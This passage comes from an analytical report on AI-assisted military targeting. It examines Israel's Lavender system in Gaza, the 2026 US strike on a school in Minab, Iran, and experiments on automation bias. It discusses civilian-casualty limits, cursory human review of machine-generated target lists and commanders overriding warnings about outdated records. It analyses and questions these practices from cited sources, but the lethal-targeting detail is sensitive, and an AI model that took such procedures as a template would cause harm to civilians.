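4. Officers compare the number of civilians expected to die with the limit then in force.
5. They choose a bomb, usually an unguided one, because guided bombs were expensive and in short supply.
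6. Aircraft bomb the house.

Targets could leave a location before the strike. Palestina Komitee's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, an advocacy group's copy of a New York Times investigation, reports that some strikes came several hours after the military had last located the target. Abraham likewise describes houses that were bombed while the target was away because nobody had checked in real time.

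A senior officer identified as "B." said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, reviewed dozens a day, and contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". At that rate, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or less than three weeks for 100 analysts working ten-hour days. These calculations are only illustrative, and a full check of the old kind probably took much longer than half an hour, but they suggest that the army could have checked each name for more than 20 seconds. One source defended the short check by saying that junior militants did not merit the manpower.

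### A 10% error across 37,000 names

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. If 10% of those names were wrong, 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. This estimate does not measure how many people Israel killed by mistake, because aircraft did not strike everyone on the list.

The estimate assumes that the sample represented the whole list. If staff checked 300 names, chance alone would leave a true error rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The army also moved the threshold, which is a bigger problem. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold usually brings in a larger share of false alarms. For example, the sample might have come from a shorter list of 27,000 names, 10% of them wrong. If a lower threshold then added 10,000 names, 40%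 of them wrong, the full list would contain 6,700 errors, or 18%.

What the staff counted as correct also matters. They reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A checker using the same loose definition would have counted these rescue workers as correct results.

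The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. If 90% of the 37,000 people on it were correctly identified, that would be 33,300 people, but Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had also found nearly every Hamas member. More probably, the list was based on a broader definition of membership than the estimate was, or it was less accurate than the sample suggested.

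Finally, the army could have the right name but follow the wrong phone. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check for a male voice could not catch those mistakes.

Because militants were a small share of Gaza's population, even 3,700 errors would be a false-alarm rate of only about 0.16% among the more than 2.2 million Gazans who were not militants.

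### The unnamed officers

The officers are all anonymous, and the number of sources behind each claim varies. The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone, and the limits of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant come from two sources. *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) covered the same claims for The Guardian on the day Abraham's article appeared. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian, so the newspaper did not find them independently.

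The officers also disagree about dates. One, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Another said officers added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, Lavender had little time to do the damage that others attribute to it.

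Still, several officers described their own part in killing civilians, and some defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People who wanted only to discredit the army would be unlikely to say such things. The officers' accounts are good evidence that at least some units worked this way, but weaker evidence of how common the practice was.

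More testimony appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender article, and Rachel Szor. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. According to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), 24 military and intelligence insiders appear in the film. Some describe AI systems that identified suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the army then bombed at home at night. They also describe hacking the phones of targets and listening to them talk to their wives and children, sometimes until shortly before a strike.

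The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film does not independently verify the testimony and that its makers did not ask the IDF to respond. It adds that the interviewees do not all corroborate one another because they discuss different subjects. For example, one describes an AI system and another describes soldiers burning homes. Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026), a Spanish version of the filmmakers' article, says they had already used some of the interviews in earlier investigations, so the film may repeat some of the 2024 evidence.

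The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that most of the interviewees were intelligence officers, who estimate civilian harm but do not decide on strikes. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the interviewees included people involved in operations and final authorisation. An officer who prepares target files could know that reviewers skipped a check but not know what a commander later considered.

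### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejects the claim that AI chooses its targets. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. It also said that it had no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

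IDF (2024), a public explanation that the military last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure more fully. An authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. A suggestion from the Gospel or a name in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for a target. Commanders must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, and may not approve strikes by category. The IDF maintains that the tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors.

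The military also told The Guardian that it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive, that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that its pilots use aircraft computers to aim unguided bombs accurately. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

| Question | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
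|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A score for almost everyone in Gaza | Cross-referenced intelligence about militants |
| What did a high score or a listing mean? | Officers treated a mark almost as an order | An analyst needs other grounds to identify a target |
| Who checked it? | One officer, mainly to confirm the person was male | An analyst, then an authorised intelligence officer |
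| How did the army limit civilian deaths? | A fixed number for all junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike |

The two sides agree on more than this table shows. Both describe one tool that combines intelligence about people and another that suggests places to target, and both say a person approves each target before a strike. They also agree that officers estimate civilian deaths in advance, that Israel used some unguided bombs and that Hamas operates among civilians. One officer, "A.", agreed with the IDF that the law allows attacks on any Hamas soldier, but objected to how many civilians the army would kill in such an attack.

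The accounts may conflict partly because the IDF mainly describes what its procedures require, whereas the officers describe what they did in the first weeks. A unit can require analysts to verify every target and still spend 20 seconds on each. But the officers say that the army authorised the short checks and the fixed limits, and the IDF denies this. Records of who opened each target file, for how long and what they read could help settle the dispute.

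The IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify militants is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold", while people make the final decisions. He did not call the system Lavender, so the IDF could have meant that the Lavender database makes no predictions. But the IDF's wider claim that it has no such system conflicts with the lecture, unless it had stopped using the one he described.

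### Machine error, thin review and policy

A civilian could die because Lavender misidentified him as a militant, because nobody examined the evidence against him, or because he lived with a militant whom the army chose to bomb at home. Better software would help most with misidentification.

The officers said Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Careful reviewers could have caught some of these errors by reading the intelligence. The check for a male voice might reveal that a wife was using the phone, but it did not protect civilian men. Some errors began with a human decision. If the people training the system counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, the software was applying that classification when it marked another civil defence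 worker.

Army policy set how many civilians a strike could kill. Besides the limits of 15 or 20 for a junior militant, the officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. One source said it authorised about 300 civilian deaths in a strike on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. For comparison, Abraham cites General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led war against Islamic State, who said the usual limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

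Earlier testimony about the Gospel describes similar limits. One of +972 Magazine's sources said a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed the army to strike any target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. Another official said that in previous operations the army would approve a strike on a house with that rating only if a senior commander lived there.

Officers could also increase the number of strikes without changing the software. One of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had fallen.

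In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) go further and call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. The testimony about high casualty limits supports the claim that officers expected many civilians to die, but it does not by itself establish that killing them was the aim. However, one officer in the film said that "the goal is to destroy". The IDF denies that it attacks civilians.

### What a more accurate model would have changed

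A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians inside. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 10% of the men it meant to kill are not militants. The table compares four possibilities.

| Situation | Houses bombed | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the men are wrongly marked | 100 | 90 | 1,010 |
| No errors, and the army cancels ten strikes | 90 | 90 | 900 |
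| No errors, and the army finds ten other militants | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% errors, with a limit of five civilian deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect identification would reduce civilian deaths by 11% if the army bombed fewer houses, but by only 1% if it replaced the wrong targets with correct ones. Replacement seems more likely, since another officer, "C.", said that after a cancelled strike "you immediately move on to the next target". Real households vary in size, so a limit of five would not have stopped every strike. But B. said that when the army lowered the limit from 15 to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was home. The army later raised it again.

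A more accurate model could have led to less checking. The army reportedly stopped requiring fuller reviews because Lavender had reached 90% accuracy in the sample, and a score of 97% would have made that decision easier to defend.

Better software for counting the people in each house might have saved more lives than better identification of militants. According to the New York Times investigation, the military often estimated how many civilians were present from phone use across a neighbourhood instead of watching the building. Abraham also reports that automated estimates of the number of civilians in each home were inaccurate. If a program predicts four civilian deaths in a house where 12 civilians are sleeping, a limit of five deaths would still allow the strike. An accurate count would rule it out, provided that commanders kept the limit low.

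Political leaders also wanted more bombing. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to bomb "with everything you've got". Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the missing targets, that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without it, and that greater precision encourages leaders to order more attacks.

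The figures support only part of this argument. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day, before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender. About half were what the officers called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, which they said the army hit mainly to pressure Hamas through civilians. Over the next 30 days the average fell to about 410 a day. Lavender therefore cannot explain the intensity of the first days, though the Gospel may have contributed. The two systems more plausibly explain how the army kept up such a pace for weeks after it had used up much of its pre-war list.

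## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces attacked a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the southern Iranian city of Minab. At least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school next to the base. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US officials have told journalists that the military's target database still listed the school building as part of the base.

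The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the public account of the decision comes from unnamed officials. The most important claim is in a July 2026 CNN report. Its sources said that the target databases carried warnings that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If they are right, commanders in the Minab case overrode a correct warning from the machine, whereas officers in Gaza reportedly accepted a machine's output after too little checking.

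### The school and the naval base

The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images show both in a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. AP, which reconstructed the day from video, satellite images and interviews, reports that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name. They mainly serve families with ties to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils in Minab were the children of officers on the base, and others came from the local Baluch minority.

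The school was easy to find in public sources. Military Times cites a Reuters investigation that found its website and social media activity. Images from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the yard, according to a summary by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, of CNN's report.

Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, staff called parents and asked them to collect their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. AP found munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound, but could not establish how many hit the school. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*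 (2026), an NPR interview, reports that at least two did.

### How many people died

Doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and said this was probably an undercount. Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths. On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

In early April the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final death toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of those teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Amnesty International also counts 156 dead, 120 of them children. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, reports at least 156 deaths.

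Airwars spent months checking identities and has names for 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, all aged 13 or younger. It estimates that the strike killed 157 to 168 people and injured another 95 to 111. This count is the best supported because outsiders can check the names, although Airwars had no access to the site.

CNN cited a higher figure from Iranian state media: 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in total. But AP gives 168 as the state media's total for everyone killed. Airwars' highest estimate of the total is also 168, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

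### The unpublished investigation

In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed this to The Washington Post (2026).

The administration has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of US missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

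After a strike, the US military assesses the damage in three stages. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two within a week, and that they indicated US responsibility. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official said that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it.

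That general reportedly submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it for further examination because, the US official said, the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Other commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used the information to avoid a similar mistake.

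In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The report does not appear to have been released by early December. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that it had killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul.

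### The old record and the 2019 note

The Minab base was probably what the military calls a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Specialised analysts add such buildings to a database years before any war. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* described layers of oversight when an entry is added, but said it may not be looked at again until commanders consider a strike. The entry for Minab could therefore have been correct when an analyst wrote it and become wrong when the school moved in.

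The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. If a fence goes up, the entry stays the same until someone changes it. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the change is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

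In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. According to Straight Arrow News' summary of CNN's report, the analyst noticed only that the site appeared to have changed. A note identifying the building as a school should have been enough to take it off the target list, whereas a note about a changed layout would have called for a closer look. The official who spoke to AP also said that the staff who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

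Other people reviewed the building and did not change the entry. The Decoder reports several such reviews, and Senator Tim Kaine complained to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

The New York Times reportedly found that the images behind the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence and the separate entrance were already visible in 2016. If both dates are right, even the old images contained evidence that the building was no longer part of the base, which makes these reviews harder to understand. A reviewer who expected to see a base might have taken the fence for internal security and a sports pitch for part of a barracks, so newer images alone might not have corrected the record.

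### Reviews in the last days before the war

Target vetting is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it is unclear whether it requested formal vetting.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes another check, in which people normally look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images from different dates.

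This procedure is weak because the software examines only what a person already finds suspicious. If reviewers noticed one in five changed sites and the software confirmed nine in ten of those, together they would catch 18% of the changes. Running the software on every site first would catch 90%, though it would also raise false alarms about new sheds and car parks. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab.

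Reviewers also had little time. According to The New Indian Express, summarising a September Bloomberg investigation, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Airwars found that the war's opening days involved more targets than the start of other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza.

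The pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each target beforehand. For example, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day for four days would have 960 hours, or about 58 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is long enough to compare two images and search the internet for a school. But the number of reviewers is not public, and several people had to examine each target.

CNN's sources said that senior Pentagon officials kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts responded by updating the records of missile launchers and aircraft first, which was sensible because those targets move and posed the most direct danger to US forces. But this order left many fixed sites with old records, and commanders still included some of those sites in the first day's strikes.

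### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN published its report on 7 July 2026. Its three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old information, and that senior commanders approved strikes despite them. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school. One source said, "It was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

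Many news outlets repeated the story, but their versions all rely on the same three people, so they do not confirm one another. Nobody has published the text of a warning or named a commander who bypassed one. A White House official neither confirmed nor denied the claim to CNN, but said that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

The alerts reportedly concerned the age of the information. They did not identify the building as a school, and most old records of military bases are probably still correct. Suppose 400 of 1,000 target records carry a warning, and eight of those 400 describe buildings that civilians now use. A commander who ordered a fresh check of all 400 would find no such mistake in 392 of them, and after so many could easily come to see the next warning as a formality.

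Still, the warnings would be worth acting on. If each check took an analyst one hour, ten analysts could finish all 400 in four ten-hour days. They would find one wrongly listed building for every 50 hours of work. That is a small effort compared with the deaths in Minab, and a real naval base would stay on the target list after being checked. The same reasoning applied to the Israeli commanders on the night of 6 October 2023.

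It is also unclear how specific the warnings were. Straight Arrow News describes flags on some of the Iranian target records. Xinhua reports that MIDB and MARS both carried a notice that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use, which could have been a general notice. If Minab's record carried a flag, someone approved that target despite it. If the notice covered the whole country, commanders may have accepted the risk for the entire list without considering Minab.

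Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the site's military classification remained high as the target passed from intelligence staff and imagery specialists to lawyers and commanders. This is hard to reconcile with a prominent warning that the record was out of date. Perhaps only senior officers saw the warnings, or there were so many that staff had stopped treating them as a reason for doubt.

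The commanders CNN's sources describe apparently understood the warnings and decided that speed mattered more. This is probably not algorithm aversion, because none of the sources reportedly said that commanders thought the warnings were false. A clearer display or better training in how the software works would do little to change such a decision.

### People, software and staff cuts

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the people who compiled the target list were to blame. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error because it can take in far more information than human staff. That may be true of a system designed to search for such information,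 but nobody has reported testing one on the Minab record.

The article appeared in March, months before the CNN and Bloomberg investigations, and part of it describes how targeting normally works rather than what happened in this case. That month Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the strike looked like a targeting failure and not an AI malfunction, though he said he had no inside knowledge.

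Bloomberg's sources also described an outdated record, but they added that staff relied too heavily on Maven and that some personnel expected it to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence. If so, they may have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This does not contradict Bloomberg's sources, because a program can work as its maker intended while its users believe it does more. Responsibility for the misunderstanding depends partly on what Palantir and the military had told those users about Maven's limits. According to Bloomberg, Palantir has since developed functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for information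 that could disqualify it. Earlier versions probably did not do this, or did not do it well enough.

It would also help to know whether Maven displayed the warnings when it combined data from the target databases. If it did not, its users lost a reason for doubt, and if it did, they had less excuse for expecting a separate alert.

No published evidence shows that AI first proposed the school as a target. CNN's sources said the data on the base was more than ten years old, so the original entry was probably older than Project Maven, which began in 2017. The Decoder repeats a claim that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not say the school was among them. Software may still have raised the site's priority or sped up its review.

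Officials and former staff also blame cuts to the teams that work to reduce civilian harm. ProPublica reported that about 200 people once did this work and that the administration eliminated around 90% of it. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts. Bloomberg's sources said nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Wes Bryant worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress ordered in 2022. He told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating its no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. But he also said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. The mistaken entry for the school was years older than the cuts, but the cuts removed people whose job might have led them to look for it.

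The claims about Minab rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon is investigating the strike | Official | Public statements by the Pentagon |
| A US missile hit the school | Unnamed officials | Preliminary findings given to several newspapers |
| The school was separate from the base by 2016 | Inferred | Satellite images |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Unnamed officials | AP and the Los Angeles Times |
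| Commanders bypassed warnings | Unnamed officials | Three sources who spoke to CNN |
| They did so for "expediency" | Unnamed officials | Two of the same three sources |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials | Bloomberg's sources; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Staff cuts made the strike more likely | Unnamed officials, partly inferred | Bloomberg's sources, a former Pentagon official who spoke to AP |
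| The school's original entry did not come from Maven | Inferred | The reported age of the record |

### A linked database

The most direct fix would be to connect the tool that held the 2019 note to the target database. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never had such a connection. If the note did identify a school, using the connection to show it to the people who maintained the target list would probably have saved the building. Albergotti's military experts said a site identified as a school comes off the list.

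Even if a linked database delivers the analyst's note, someone must still decide whether the analyst or the existing entry is right, and a system that depends on manual input could leave the disagreement in a queue for years. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern. A safer design would automatically suspend the target until someone had answered the note. Even then, a linked database can help only with changes that somebody has already noticed.

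### An automatic check against public maps

Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings, so a broad search would probably have found it, but a search of only one map might have missed it. The software would also need to match places by coordinates, because more than 30 schools share the name Shajareh Tayyebeh.

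In the example of 1,000 targets, eight of which civilians now use, suppose the check finds six of the eight and wrongly flags 5% of the other 992, or about 50. Six of its 56 alerts, about 11%, would be correct. An analyst who spent an hour on each alert could resolve them all in 56 hours, compared with 400 hours for rechecking every record that carries an age warning, but the check would miss two of the eight buildings.

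An adversary could also put a false school on a public map to protect a base, so the check should start a review instead of removing targets by itself. Treating a clean result as proof that a site is military is a more dangerous mistake, because many clinics and schools do not appear on any public map. A reviewer who did this would repeat the error that some staff reportedly made with Maven.

### A mandatory stop on expired records

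If CNN's account is accurate, the software alerted commanders to the problem but let them continue. A mandatory stop would keep a target off the strike list until someone had renewed its record. Of the five remedies considered here, this one matches the reported failure most closely. It would not depend on a commander being willing to accept a delay at a critical moment, or on anyone noticing the school.

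The stop would work only if reviewers properly re-examined the target at each renewal. Reviewers had reportedly revalidated the school several times, and a tired analyst could clear the stop by looking at the same old image and entering today's date. To prevent this, the software could require a recent image, a search of public sources, and the reviewer's name for each renewal.

Commanders would also want to be able to bypass the stop in emergencies, such as when a launcher is about to fire. Under pressure to deliver targets, they might use the same exception for everything else. Restricting it to moving targets would help, because a naval base stays in place while an analyst checks it, although its crews may leave and an attacker may lose the advantage of surprise.

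### More reviewers

Extra staff would give each target more attention. If the ten members of Central Command's former civilian-harm team had each worked 12 hours a day for four days, they would have had about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. One person working the same hours would have had less than three minutes per target.

Adding reviewers does not help much if they all start from the same record. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a wrong entry, all three would miss only one in eight. But intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reportedly all accepted the classification of the Minab site, and each person's confidence may have reassured the next. A reviewer assigned to look for civilians using sources outside the target database is more likely to find a school than another person who reads the same file.

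The military could not quickly hire targeting specialists. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for these jobs even in 2017. He also said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### A slower tempo

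CNN's sources said that analysts ran out of time to update every record. A slower campaign would have let them reach the lower-priority sites only if leaders had used the extra days to update old records instead of adding more targets. The entry for Minab was still uncorrected when the war began, about seven years after the analyst's note, even though nobody was rushing to prepare an attack for most of that period.

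The launchers and aircraft were the most urgent threats, and analysts had already updated the records for many of them. US forces could also have struck those on the first day and waited to strike fixed buildings with expired records until someone had examined them. The opening attack would have been smaller, and some Iranian forces would have had time to leave their bases.

A short delay might have saved most of the children even if nobody had corrected the database. The authorities closed schools nationwide that morning, and parents were already collecting their children when the missiles hit. By evening the building would probably have been almost empty.

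## Experiments on how people respond to machine advice and alarms

In an experiment, researchers decide which advice is wrong, so they can count how many people follow it. The strikes in Gaza and Minab can't show how often people accept bad advice, because nobody has published a count of the correct and incorrect outputs that officers saw beforehand. Depending on the study, people followed wrong or random advice in between one in twelve and two in three cases.

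### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised for five rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and the pictures showed only some of the aircraft's features.

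In most rounds, a teammate then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. The advice was therefore right only about half the time, even when the teammate had completed extensive testing.

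Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rate after a contradiction was probably higher, since random advice would have agreed with about half of the first answers. How often people switched on an AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI:

| Measure | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
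| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They had predicted that complete novices would distrust AI, people with some knowledge would trust it too much, and the best informed would rely on it about as much as its accuracy warranted.

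The rise and fall fits that prediction, but on three of the four measures the best-informed people switched even less than the novices. A low switching rate doesn't prove good judgment, because someone who ignores all advice never switches. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which is better evidence of good judgment. The best-informed end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

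Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Following random advice doesn't make a guesser less accurate, so some of these changes were harmless in this experiment.

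### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier public sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

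| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 72% | 43% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Easier rounds in which they switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, only for rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switching on advice from a fully tested teammate | 8.5% | 11.7% |
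| Switching on advice from a teammate still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. In the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against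 the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, but the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

Cadets switched answers almost twice as often for a fully tested teammate as for one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost the same. The fully tested teammate was no more accurate in this experiment, but the cadets couldn't have known that, and it is sensible to listen more to a well-tested system. This habit would protect officers well against an unproven system, but leave them vulnerable to one that passed its tests and then failed in the field.

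The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures are doubtful. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of 516 rounds, but only about half of the 516 can have included correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject almost 90% of the correct advice they received. Yet cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, so they would usually have given the correct answer before the AI did, leaving them nothing to reject. The count probably includes those rounds, in which case it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

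This gap in the evidence matters because cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The paper's text gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%. People who stick to their first answer will resist wrong advice but also ignore correct warnings. A reliable count of how often cadets rejected correct advice after a wrong first answer would show whether they were judging the advice well or just keeping their first answers.

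### A robot that disagreed at random

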